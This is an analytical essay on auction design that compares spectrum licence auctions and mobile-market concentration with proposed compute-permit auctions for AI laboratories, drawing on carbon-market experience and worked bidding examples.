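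Opponents also argue more broadly that reserving spectrum for an entrant puts it to worse use if the entrant has higher costs than the incumbents and doesn't offer lower prices or anything new. The usual example is the American C block, which sat mostly idle for years while its small-business winners went through bankruptcy. Cramton and colleagues support reserving licences in the right circumstances, but they still advise regulators to "first, do no harm".

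### Bidding credits

A bidding credit is a discount for certain bidders. With a 25 percent credit, a company that wins with a bid of 100 pays 75. The credit makes an entrant more competitive but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

In the monopoly example, a 25 percent credit lets an entrant willing to pay 35 bid up to 35/0.75, or about 47. The monopolist still wins because it would pay up to 65, but the credit raises the price it pays. The entrant would need a credit of just over 46 percent to win. The table assumes that two or more equally strong entrants take part.

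| Rule | Winner | Government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone bids on equal terms | Monopolist | 35 |
| 25 percent credit for entrants | Monopolist | 47 |
| 50 percent credit for entrants | Entrant | 35 |
| Licence reserved for entrants | Entrant | 35 |

A government could therefore use a moderate credit to raise money and a large one to create a competitor, but in practice it doesn't know what the licence is worth to either side. If it tried to set the credit at the public value of an extra competitor, every company involved would lobby over the figure.

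The FCC has mostly given bidding credits to small businesses, which are not necessarily the best entrants. MCI, for example, would have been a new mobile competitor in 1994, but it was far too big to qualify. In an early paging auction, small businesses had a 25 percent credit on some licences, but they bid so hard against each other that even after the discount they paid slightly more than the winners of similar licences that carried no credit. The credit therefore gave them no real saving and cost the government little or nothing. Cramton and colleagues conclude that small-business credits had little effect on competition among American mobile operators.

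Credits also give large companies a reason to bid through small ones. If the monopolist in the example can bid through a small affiliate, it wins at 47, pays 35, and still keeps the entrant out. Large operators backed small bidders such as Alaska Native Wireless and Salmon PCS in early FCC auctions, and the agency gradually tightened its rules on who controlled small bidders. By 2026 credits had almost disappeared. The FCC's *Auction 113* (2026) lists discounts of $541,250 in a sale that raised $3.57 billion.

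### How many networks are left

Regulators often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000. Four equal companies have an HHI of 4 × 25², or 2,500, and three have an HHI of about 3,333. If two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, so a merger between companies with 20 and 15 percent adds 600. The FCC examines a mobile merger more closely if the HHI would exceed 2,800 after a rise of at least 100, or if it would rise by 250 or more, whatever its level.

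The table shows the number of national networks in three countries and the HHI each market would have if its networks were all the same size. Actual markets are usually more concentrated because some networks are much bigger than others.

| Country | 2003 | 2015 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 (1,667) | 4 (2,500) | 3 (3,333) |
| Britain | 5 (2,000) | 4 (2,500) | 3 (3,333) |
| Germany | 4 (2,500) | 3 (3,333) | 4 (2,500) |

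Before the auctions, a typical American city had two cellular companies, which means a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of at least 5,000. By 2003 there were six national operators, and the FCC put the average HHI across local markets at 2,151. After Cingular bought AT&T Wireless and Sprint merged with Nextel, the average reached 2,848 by 2008. The government stopped AT&T from buying T-Mobile in 2011 but let T-Mobile buy Sprint in 2020, leaving three national networks. In 2025 T-Mobile took over most of UScellular, the largest regional operator.

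American customers don't seem to have paid more as a result, at least on the simplest measures. Monthly revenue per connection fell from $37.85 in 2018 to $33.56 in 2023, according to figures from the industry association CTIA reproduced by the FCC (2024). In official price data, wireless service got 3.6 percent cheaper in the year to March 2026. But connections include watches and cars, which cost less to connect than phones, so their growing number pulls down the average revenue per connection. Prices might also have fallen faster with a fourth strong network.

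Three, for which Britain had reserved a licence in 2000, became the country's fifth network in 2003. Orange and T-Mobile merged their British businesses in 2010, which left four. In 2016 the European Commission blocked Three's owner from buying O2 because it expected higher prices. In 2024 the British competition authority allowed Vodafone and Three to merge. It had also worried about higher bills, but it accepted a binding promise to invest in the network, a three-year cap on some tariffs, and guaranteed terms for companies that rent network capacity. The merger, completed in May 2025, created the country's largest mobile company.

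Germany sold six 3G licences in 2000, but neither of the two new entrants built a lasting network. The four incumbents became three in 2014, when Telefónica bought E-Plus. As a condition, Telefónica had to sell network capacity to a smaller company, Drillisch, which later joined 1&1. In 2019, 1&1 bought its own frequencies at auction for about €1.1 billion, and at the end of 2023 it started mobile service on its own network. Germany regained a fourth network through a merger condition followed by an auction, though for now 1&1 is much smaller than the other three operators and depends on them where it has no coverage.

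### DISH and the fourth American network

The United States also tried to create a fourth network after a merger. It relied on DISH, which had already shown how a large firm could use small-business credits.

DISH was a satellite television company with no mobile network. In the AWS-3 auction of 2014 to 2015, it put up most of the money for two bidders, Northstar and SNR. The two companies won licences for about $13.3 billion and claimed a 25 percent small-business credit on all of them, a discount of $3.3 billion. In August 2015 the FCC ruled that DISH, which had annual revenue of about $14 billion, in effect controlled both companies, so neither qualified as a small business.

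Northstar and SNR then paid full price for most of the licences and defaulted on the rest, which were worth about as much as the discount they had lost. They fought the FCC in court until 2023 and lost. The returned licences covered parts of New York, Chicago and Boston, and nobody used them for more than ten years.

DISH got a chance to become a mobile operator when T-Mobile bought Sprint. The Justice Department worried that the deal would leave only three national networks, so it allowed it on condition that DISH buy Sprint's prepaid brand, Boost, and build its own network. DISH could use T-Mobile's network in the meantime. It already held many licences, including 600 MHz licences it had bought for about $6.2 billion in 2017, and it bought 3.45 GHz licences for about $7.3 billion in 2022.

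DISH's network never attracted many customers. DISH had 9.4 million mobile subscribers in 2020 and about 7 million at the end of 2024, or 1.2 percent of American connections. In May 2025 only 1.3 million of them were on its own network. By the end of the year DISH had spent more than $13 billion building that network, or about $10,000 for each of those customers. EchoStar, a satellite company under the same control, merged with DISH at the end of 2023 and became responsible for its debts. In mid-2025 EchoStar began missing interest payments, while the FCC was investigating whether it had met its construction deadlines.

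EchoStar then sold much of its spectrum for far more than DISH had paid, even though DISH had failed as a phone company. AT&T agreed in August 2025 to pay $23 billion for the 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz licences, which had cost DISH about $13.5 billion at auction. SpaceX agreed to buy about 65 MHz more, to connect phones directly to satellites. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) put the total at $42.6 billion.

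The Rural Wireless Association and Public Knowledge objected that EchoStar's sale of spectrum to AT&T would remove a possible fourth network. The FCC replied that EchoStar had never played a significant role and would continue to sell mobile service, mostly over AT&T's network. Judged by current market share, the FCC was right. Even a full merger between EchoStar and a company with 35 percent of the market would have raised the HHI, an index of market concentration, by only 84 points, too little to trigger a closer review. But the HHI is based on the customers a company has now, and the reason for supporting DISH was the competition it might provide later. Public Knowledge conceded that AT&T was a better buyer than Verizon or T-Mobile, since it had less spectrum than they did.

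Some of the companies that built the network are still waiting to be paid. Starting in September 2025, DISH Wireless, the EchoStar subsidiary that had hired them, told thousands of contractors and landlords that it no longer had to honour their contracts. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2026. The FCC had made EchoStar set aside $2.4 billion for unpaid builders, while Capacity valued the tower contracts at more than $9 billion. EchoStar's side then suggested that the fund might have to repay an $8.8 billion loan between two EchoStar subsidiaries. The FCC ruled that out in a second order under the same title (July 2026). At the Justice Department's request, a federal judge also released DISH from its promise to build a nationwide network (Law360, *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*).

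In June 2026 the FCC resold the AWS-3 licences that DISH had given back. DISH's parent company, EchoStar, would have to pay the difference if the resale raised less than the first sale, so it had a reason to push up the price. According to Fierce Network's *Verizon emerges as biggest winner in AWS-3 auction*, EchoStar essentially kept bidding until the total passed $2.9 billion and it no longer owed a penalty. It won only two licences, both in Guam. Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T won 194 of the 200 licences, and Verizon accounted for 88.5 percent of the spending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Accounts for 88 Percent of AWS-3 Auction Spending* (2026).

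The sale increased Verizon's total holdings of comparable mid-band spectrum by less than 2 percent, even though the result looks like incumbents keeping everyone else out. Verizon already used neighbouring frequencies, and signals on the new ones travel further than on much of what it had. SpaceX, the most plausible new competitor, bid in only six markets and won two licences for $8.5 million. In October it bought 800 MHz licences to launch its own mobile service, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Acquires Grain Management's 800 MHz Spectrum Portfolio* (2026). It could do that without winning an auction, though it had to find an owner willing to sell. In June, David Barden, an analyst quoted by Fierce Network, had doubted that it made sense to enter a saturated market last and with the least spectrum.

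### Auctions, mergers and the cost of a network

The auctions were partly responsible for the extra networks of the early 2000s. The American cap and Britain's reserved licence ensured that newcomers won, although governments could have chosen newcomers by another method. Releasing more spectrum mattered at least as much, because a third or fourth company needed frequencies to build a network, however it was chosen.

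The number of competitors later fell through mergers, which governments could have stopped and sometimes did. The United States kept four national networks for nine years after it blocked AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile, and Britain kept four for nine years after the European Commission blocked the sale of O2. Both countries then allowed a different merger. The number of networks today therefore depends more directly on merger decisions than on how governments sold the licences.

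Regulators could not choose just any number of operators, however, because a network has large costs that don't depend much on how many customers it has. Suppose customers pay operators a total of 36 a year more than it costs to serve them, and each national network costs 10 a year to run and upgrade. Three equal operators would receive 12 each and make a profit, but four would receive 9 each and lose money, even if their licences were free. A fourth could survive only if it ran a cheaper network, attracted new customers or found an owner willing to cover its losses. Blocking a merger in that situation may only delay one of the operators running out of money.

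UScellular had this kind of problem. Its network covered about 10 percent of Americans but served only 1 percent of connections, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), which supported the company's sale to T-Mobile. UScellular had to keep paying for 5G upgrades while it lost customers. Opponents argued that moving its spectrum to the three largest operators would make it nearly impossible for a fourth to emerge, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *RWA, CWA and EchoStar file FCC petitions against T-Mobile's acquisition of UScellular*. Both arguments can be right, because a regional company may be too small to survive alone and its disappearance may still make entry harder for a new competitor.

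Countries that didn't auction their 3G licences also lost operators. Spain chose its four winners by beauty contest in 2000, and the newcomer among them, Xfera, launched six years later as Yoigo. MásMóvil bought it in 2016 and merged with Orange's Spanish business in 2024. Yoigo had paid very little for its licence, so a high auction price can't explain why it didn't remain independent.

A high licence fee could push a company into a merger if it borrowed the money, as DISH's debts suggest. Otherwise a high fee gives it no extra reason to merge, because the money is already spent and merging saves the same amount on masts and shops whatever the licence cost.

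Auctions are also connected, less obviously, with later mergers, because the buyer of a licence can usually resell it. As in the original auction, an incumbent may offer a struggling rival more than any newcomer would, partly to stop a newcomer from getting the spectrum. By then the auction's limits may have expired. Canada tried to prevent this by forbidding the winners of reserved licences to sell them to the three big operators for five years. In 2013 it also stopped Telus from buying Mobilicity, which was running out of money. Mobilicity spent most of the next two years under court protection from its creditors, and in 2015 the government let Rogers buy it.

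## How does a compute allowance differ from a spectrum licence?

Many of the problems in spectrum auctions arose because a licence covers one band in one area for many years, and a company that fails to win it may find no good substitute. A government could make compute permits identical, issue millions of them, and sell new ones every year. No such permit exists yet, so the right-hand column of the table describes what a government could choose.

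| | Spectrum licence | Compute permit |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the total | Physics, and decisions about which bands to release | The law or agreement that sets the cap |
| Divisibility | Low, because a network needs a band of a certain width | High, down to one chip or one chip-hour |
| Sameness of units | Licences differ by frequency and area | Identical, if the regulator can convert between types of chip |
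| Duration | Usually 10 to 20 years, often renewed | Anything from an hour to the life of a chip |
| Location | Valid only in a stated area | Could be valid anywhere in the country |
| Other assets needed | Masts, compatible phones, customers | Chips, data centres, electricity |
| Resale | Slow, and usually needs the regulator's approval | Could be as quick as a bank transfer |
| Measuring use | Interference reveals most illegal use | Someone has to count chips or meter their work |

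The regulator would have to do more of the work of detecting cheating with compute allowances than with spectrum licences. An unlicensed transmitter disrupts the service of a company that paid for the band, and that company will complain, but an unlicensed chip in a warehouse doesn't slow down anyone else's chips. Widespread cheating would still hurt allowance holders by making their allowances less valuable, but no one company would notice a particular cheat.

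A government that wants more mobile spectrum has to move existing users out of a band, as the FCC did with television stations, whereas the government could double the number of compute permits by changing a number in a regulation.

### Permits to install chips or permits to use them

Plan A would sell permits to build compute. A company would buy a permit before adding a chip and could then run the chip for as long as it lasted. A government could instead sell permits to use compute. A company would then need a permit for every chip-hour or chip-year, including on chips it already owned.

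Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, and the cap makes compute so scarce that the chip brings in $10,000 a year after running costs. Ignoring interest, a new chip earns $50,000 over its life, so a company would pay up to $20,000 for permission to install it.

If the law exempts chips that are already in place, a company with a million of them also earns $10,000 a year on each, without buying permits. The cap raises its earnings by $4 billion a year. A newcomer has to pay $50,000 for a chip and a permit, while the established company paid $30,000 for the same chip.

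If the permits are for using chips, both companies pay for them. The price of a one-year permit settles at about $4,000, which leaves $6,000 a year to cover the cost of the chip. The established company pays the government $4 billion a year and gets no windfall.

Permits to use chips can be much harsher if the cap is below the number companies have already installed. Suppose there are 10 million chips in the country and the government sells permits to run only 8 million. Two million chips must then stand idle, and owners will bid nearly as much as a running chip could earn to keep theirs on. If a running chip now earns $12,000 a year, the permit price rises to about $12,000 and the owner is left with almost nothing. Companies that had borrowed to buy chips could be in the same trouble as the phone companies of 2001. An installation cap that exempts existing chips avoids this, but it can't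 reduce the total number of chips until old ones wear out.

A government could reduce the cost to chip owners by giving them some use permits for free in the early years. It could also require a permit each year for every installed chip, whether or not the chip is running. An inspector could check compliance by counting chips, without metering the work, and the charge would be the same for old and new chips. But a company that had paid for the whole year would have a strong incentive to run its chips day and night.

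### What one permit buys

A permit for one chip allows more computation whenever a company replaces the chip with a faster one. Plan A deals with this by counting in H100-equivalents, but the conversion isn't obvious. Bornstein and Bedi credit an H100 with about 134 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's figure is about 990 trillion for the parts of the chip that multiply matrices, which do most of the computation in AI.

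By Nvidia's figures, the newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. With each chip at its lowest precision, the B200 is about 4.5 times as fast, because it can do 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 can't. If a regulator counted one B200 as 2.3 H100s, a company that served its customers with 4-bit models would get nearly twice as much computing from each permit by switching to B200s. Chip designers would soon learn to favour the kinds of speed that the formula didn't count.

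This problem would be larger if the cap counted electricity instead. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt by a factor of more than thirty. Some of that cut may have come from cleaner power, but any electricity saved would let a company answer more prompts with the same permit.

Better algorithms loosen a compute cap even when the regulator counts operations perfectly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, performance that takes 2.8 permits to reach today would take one permit a year later. A government that wanted to hold the capability of the best models constant would have to cut the cap by about 65 percent a year, or by about 45 percent if the halving time were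 14 months and 81 percent if it were 5. I doubt any government could choose the right cut in advance, or keep making cuts of that size.

Spectrum has also become more productive, since each generation of mobile technology carries more data per megahertz. This gain was welcome, because nobody limited spectrum in order to limit data.

The effect of this progress on permit prices is hard to predict. A laboratory with a fixed amount of work would need fewer permits, but cheaper AI might attract so many customers that the laboratory needed more. Growiec and colleagues expect physical hardware to become the main bottleneck once AI can perform all essential tasks, and AI software's share of income to shrink towards zero. If they are right, a permit for a chip should hold its value better than a permit for a quantity of AI output.

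### What a changing cap does to the price

The value of a long permit depends on how many more the government will issue. In the example, permission to run one chip is worth $4,000 this year. If companies expect that to continue, a five-year permit is worth $20,000. Now suppose the cap is due to rise quickly, and companies expect the value of a year's permission to halve every year. The same permit is then worth $7,750 ($4,000 + $2,000 + $1,000 + $500 + $250). If the government announced this faster schedule after a company had paid $20,000, the company would lose $12,250 per permit.

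The future cap is a common value in the auction sense, because it is the same for every bidder and none of them knows it. The 3G bidders had to guess about customers and technology. Because the seller sets the cap, bidders for long-term compute permits would also have to guess about politics, and the company with the best political connections might guess best. Publishing the cap several years ahead would help if companies believed the seller would keep to it.

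Long permits also give companies a reason to lobby against new ones, since a company that has bought five years' worth gains if the government later issues fewer to others and loses if it issues more. If evidence of danger led the government to tighten the cap suddenly, it would have to buy permits back, or cancel them and expect lawsuits. With one-year permits, the government could sell fewer the next year, but companies would have less certainty when planning data centres. A mixture may be sensible, with some permits sold a few years ahead and the rest annually.

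### Selling identical permits by sealed bid

Exposure, the risk of winning only part of a useful set of licences, largely disappears when the units are small and identical. A laboratory that needs 40 permits and wins 25 can try to buy the other 15 from any holder. It could still be unable to start a training run that needed all 40 at once if no one was selling, so a government might allow some all-or-nothing bids.

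Compute is much less uniform than permission to use it. Bloomberg describes buyers who need an uninterrupted stretch of time, or who would, at the right price, accept more hours on older H100s instead of fewer on B200s. A market in actual chip time may therefore need to allow bids on combinations. A permit valid on any chip at any time of the year avoids most of this complexity, so a simpler auction format will do.

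In a uniform-price auction, each company submits a sealed list of how many permits it wants at each price. The auctioneer accepts bids from highest to lowest until the permits run out. Every winner then pays the same price, usually the lowest accepted bid.

| Bid | Price offered per permit | Permits wanted | Running total | Permits won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, first bid | $50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
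| Company B, first bid | $45 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Company C | $35 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| Company A, second bid | $30 | 20 | 120 | 0 |
| Company B, second bid | $25 | 20 | 140 | 0 |

The permits run out partway through Company C's bid, so C gets 20 of the 30 it asked for, and every winner pays $35 per permit. The government collects $3,150. If it had set a reserve price of $40, it would have sold only 70 permits and collected $2,800, leaving 20 unissued.

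With these bids, the government would have collected $4,050 if each company had paid what it bid. But companies would then have bid less, and one that bid too low could have lost permits it valued highly. Under a uniform price, A can safely bid $50 for permits it badly needs, because it will probably pay less. Large companies still have a reason to reduce their demand, since asking for fewer permits might lower the price of every permit.

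The format also works with Christoph's risk multiplier. Suppose two developers would each pay $1,000 for permission to use one unit of compute. The one with a multiplier of 0.8 would pay up to $1,250 for a permit, because each permit covers 1.25 units. The one with a multiplier of 1.5 would pay up to $667. The safer developer therefore tends to win more permits without any special auction rule.

### How carbon markets run their auctions

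Governments already auction billions of dollars' worth of emission allowances, each covering about a tonne of carbon dioxide. The European Union has auctioned more than half of its allowances since 2013, and most of its power stations have to buy theirs. Bornstein and Bedi describe the EU and California as distributing allowances for free, which is true for many factories but leaves out the EU's auctions. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which covers power stations in a group of north-eastern American states, has auctioned most of its allowances from the start.

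| | EU | RGGI | California, with Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Several auctions a week | Quarterly since 2008 | Quarterly since 2012 |
| Most that one buyer can win | No standing limit, though the auction platform can impose one | 25% of a sale | 25% for companies that need allowances, 4% for others |
| Price floor | None published, but a sale is void if the price is far below the market's | $1.86 at the start, rising later | $10 at the start, rising by 5% a year plus inflation |
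| Reserve | Takes in allowances when too many are unused and releases some when few are | Sells extra allowances above a trigger price | Sells extra allowances at set high prices, with a ceiling since 2021 |

Each auction matters less when auctions are frequent. A company that bids too low in March can try again in June or buy from another company in the meantime, whereas a phone company that lost a 3G auction might wait a decade for the next one. The EU's rule for voiding sales depends on an active market outside the auction, which gives officials a comparison price.

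The case for sealed bids has some experimental support. In *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits*, Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues (2009) had participants bid for permits in two sealed-bid auctions, one uniform-price and one pay-as-bid, and in a rising clock auction. Both sealed formats raised more money than the clock auction, whether or not the participants could talk to each other. In the clock auction, participants only had to coordinate on how many permits to ask for, but with sealed bids they also had to coordinate on price. The same group had recommended the uniform-price format to the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) before it opened.

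RGGI's independent market monitor has regularly reported no sign of anticompetitive bidding. That is reassuring about the format, but a typical RGGI auction has dozens of companies and traders bidding, so we can't infer much from these reports about a sale with five serious buyers.

The floors have been useful mainly because governments issued too many allowances. In September 2011 RGGI offered about 42 million and sold only 7.5 million, at the minimum price. Emissions had fallen far below the cap, partly because cheap gas had replaced coal. The states cut the cap by 45 percent in 2014, and prices recovered. In May 2016 California sold only about 11 percent of the current allowances it offered, again at the floor. Demand was weak partly because businesses were challenging the auctions in court and nobody knew whether the programme would continue after 2020. Demand returned in 2017, when a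 court upheld the auctions and the legislature extended the programme.

Prices have swung more in the EU, which has no published price floor. An emissions allowance cost about €30 in April 2006. In 2007 it cost almost nothing, because companies had more allowances than they needed and couldn't carry the surplus into 2008. The price reached about €100 in February 2023 and was little more than half that a year later.

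A fixed supply makes such swings likely. If companies can't quickly change how much they emit, a small change in demand moves the price a long way. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2019) analysed California's market and concluded that the price was much more likely to end up near the floor or the ceiling than in between. Demand for AI compute changes faster than demand for electricity, so I expect permit prices to be at least as unstable.

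A price floor would work for compute much as it does for carbon. A price ceiling would be more difficult, because RGGI keeps prices down by issuing allowances beyond its normal cap, and a country that had promised others a fixed compute total couldn't issue extra ones. It would have to hold some allowances back from the ordinary auctions and release them when prices rose. Once those were gone, it would have to let the price rise.

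### Where the comparison with carbon fails

Christoph warns against taking the analogy too far. He writes that "compute is not harm" and wants permits to be one layer of regulation alongside model evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from a hospital or a casino, but the harm from a given amount of compute depends on whether it runs a translation service or helps design a weapon.

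One of the main attractions of trading carbon allowances is that a sale from a power station to a cement works leaves the climate no worse off. Trading compute allowances can increase the danger from AI if that danger comes from the most capable model. If ten small AI companies sell their permits to the largest laboratory, total compute stays the same, but the laboratory may then be able to train a model that none of them could have trained alone.

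Saving permits for later raises a similar problem. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that it matters little whether a company emits a tonne this year or next, so carbon markets usually let companies keep unused allowances. A laboratory can't save chip-hours, but if it saved three years of permits to use them, it could use them all on one enormous training run. A regulator would probably want use permits to expire for this reason.

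The most serious difference concerns efficiency. A carbon cap is supposed to make companies produce the same electricity with less pollution. Bornstein and Bedi hope a compute cap would encourage similar efficiency, and cite DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that responded to American limits on chip exports by building models that needed much less computing power. Such gains help if the cap is meant to save energy, but they undermine a cap meant to slow the development of dangerous AI, and a high permit price would give companies more reason to pursue them.

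Christoph's risk multiplier is a partial answer, because it charges less careful laboratories more for compute. He compares it to bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier loans, and he admits that banks game those rules. A multiplier would need evaluators who could reliably judge a laboratory's safeguards, and a mistake in the laboratory's favour would save it a great deal of money.

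### Can people trade computer time?

People have auctioned computer time for almost sixty years. Ivan Sutherland's *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968) describes a system at Harvard in which users bid for hours on a shared PDP-1 computer in a make-believe currency called yen. More important projects received more yen. Users got their yen back after the booked time had passed, so they had no reason to hoard them or spend them all at the end of the month. Popular hours became expensive, and people moved their work to other times if they could.

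*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely et al., 2009) describes a similar but much larger experiment at Google, in which engineering teams bid for long-term bundles of processing power, memory and storage. A simulated clock auction set the prices, which started higher in crowded data centres than in half-empty ones. Some teams moved to cheaper data centres, while others paid large premiums to stay because moving their software would have cost more. The teams all belonged to one company, and Google could overrule the market, so the experiment provides little evidence about rivals that might gain by depriving each other of compute.

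Commercial auctions of compute followed the AI boom. Compute Exchange has held them since February 2025 and says it has facilitated over $1 billion in compute supply, though that may not be the value of what it sold. Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) invited sealed bids for a cluster of H100s by the week. Winners would pay their own bids, and ties would go to the earlier bid. Fluence opened its auctions in August 2026 with more than 6,000 chips in 13 countries, according to a press release carried by Fortune (2026).

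In July 2025 Auctionomics (Paul Milgrom's auction-design company) and OneChronos (which runs an electronic market for American shares) announced that they would build the first financial market for AI computing capacity. It is the best-known project of its kind, but the market does not appear to have opened by December 2026, although the companies were hinting in September 2025 that a launch was imminent. The companies' hardest problem was deciding what to sell, according to Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*. Buyers think in terms of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, while sellers think in terms of clusters of chips available for certain periods. Milgrom said they had found a standard building block but wouldn't explain it, and OneChronos declined to name any participants.

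Futures contracts, which let companies fix a price now for compute they will need later, have also been delayed. The exchange operator CME wanted to launch contracts on chip rental prices in early October 2026, but the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, did not approve them in time (The Information, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). CME's chief executive complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The regulator received more than 100 responses when it asked for views on such contracts, and other exchanges were still seeking approval in mid-November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

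Compute is tradable, though standardising it has taken longer than its promoters hoped. A reliable rental price would help a government set a reserve price for permits. In the earlier example, a chip earned $10,000 a year after running costs and cost $6,000 a year to own, so a one-year permit was worth about $4,000. An official who could see both figures could set the reserve price a little below that.

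## What would an auction among AI laboratories repeat, and which rules would prevent it?

The main bidders in an American auction of compute permits would probably be five laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much compute each one used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column gives each laboratory's share of the combined total.

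| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

These shares give an HHI of about 2,200, close to the average for American mobile markets in 2003, but the shares are out of date. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If each company's compute grew in line with its spending, Anthropic would have almost caught up with OpenAI by the end of the year.

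### Laboratories and their landlords

Several of the likely bidders are one another's suppliers, customers or part-owners, as some 3G bidders were. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. SpaceX, which has its own laboratory, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

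Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google leads, with about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022 (Epoch AI, *Who owns the world's compute?*). If companies needed permits to install chips, these owners would do most of the bidding, and OpenAI would depend on Microsoft and Oracle to bid enough. OpenAI could bid for itself if permits were required for using chips instead.

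The number of bidders also depends on what the cap covers. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* suggests that the five laboratories are probably not the main users. Google and Meta, for example, run large AI systems that choose advertisements and recommend posts. If the cap covered all AI compute, those businesses would compete with the laboratories for permits, along with banks, hospitals and thousands of other cloud customers. There might be only five serious bidders under a cap like Christoph's, which covers high-stakes training runs.

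### What they already owe

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg tally cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years. The other $1.9 trillion is for equipment, energy, buildings and other purchases, not all for data centres. Alphabet's commitments passed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier, and Meta's passed $800 billion.

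The tally leaves out existing leases and debt, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), so the companies owe more than it shows. Alphabet and Meta are among the most profitable companies in history, but both now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on running and expanding their businesses than they take in. Oracle was the first of the five to have negative free cash flow and expects it to last until 2028. It plans to have suppliers finance some of its equipment and customers pay in advance.

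Some laboratories could afford to bid more than others. OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, which was less than its revenue. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget was larger than its revenue, so it would have to pay for permits with investors' money. Google could pay with money from its advertising business. In a year when investors were nervous, Google might win permits that OpenAI could have used better.

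### A sale of 100 permits

Suppose four laboratories want 100 permits. Each has some urgent work, for which it would pay a high price, and some less urgent work.

| Laboratory | Most urgent work | Less urgent work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 permits at 10 each | 40 permits at 7 each |
| B | 30 permits at 9 each | 30 permits at 6 each |
| C | 20 permits at 8 each | 20 permits at 5 each |
| D | 20 permits at 6.5 each | None |

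They submit sealed bids, and every winner pays the highest losing bid for each permit. If all four bid what permits are worth to them, A wins 50, B wins 30 and C wins 20. The highest losing bid is 7, and it comes from A, which asked for 80 permits and got only 50. The government receives 700.

A can do better by asking for only 50 permits. It still wins 50, but the highest losing bid is now D's 6.5, so A saves 25 and the government receives 650. A has no reason to cut its demand further, because it would have to settle for 30 permits to bring the price down to 6, and its profit would fall from 145 to 120.

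D wins nothing, but its participation raises the government's revenue. If D had stayed away, the highest losing bid would have been B's 6, and revenue would have been 600.

Now suppose A also earns an extra 8 in profit from each permit beyond its first 40, because holding it keeps compute away from rivals. Those permits are worth 15 to A instead of 7, so it asks for 70 and gets them, and C gets none. The highest losing bid is C's 8, so the government receives 800. A gains 290, compared with 225 if it had kept to 50 permits, and both figures include the benefit of denying permits to rivals.

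A limit on holdings prevents this. If no laboratory may hold more than 40 percent of the permits, A gets 40 percent, B gets 30, C gets 20 and D gets the last 10.

| | A | B | C | D | Price | Government receives | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buys only for its own use | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 6.5 | 650 | 3,800 |
| A also gains by excluding rivals | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 800 | 5,800 |
| 40 percent limit | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 6.5 | 650 | 3,000 |

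The government earns most when A shuts out two of its three competitors. The second sale puts the permits to less valuable use, because A uses 20 of them for work worth 7, and C would have used them for work worth 8. A finance minister would still see the sale as a success, because revenue is up by 23 percent. An official can't tell from the bids that more than half of A's bid of 15 comes from the value of harming rivals.

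A would take C's permits even with a weaker motive than in this example, as long as denying a permit to a rival is worth more than 4.75 to A. If it were worth more than 9, A would take 80 permits and displace some of B's most urgent work too.

The 40 percent limit moves ten permits from A, whose uses for them are worth 7 each, to D, whose uses are worth 6.5 each. This reduces the total value of the work done with the permits by only 5 out of 900. Revenue is the same as in the first sale.

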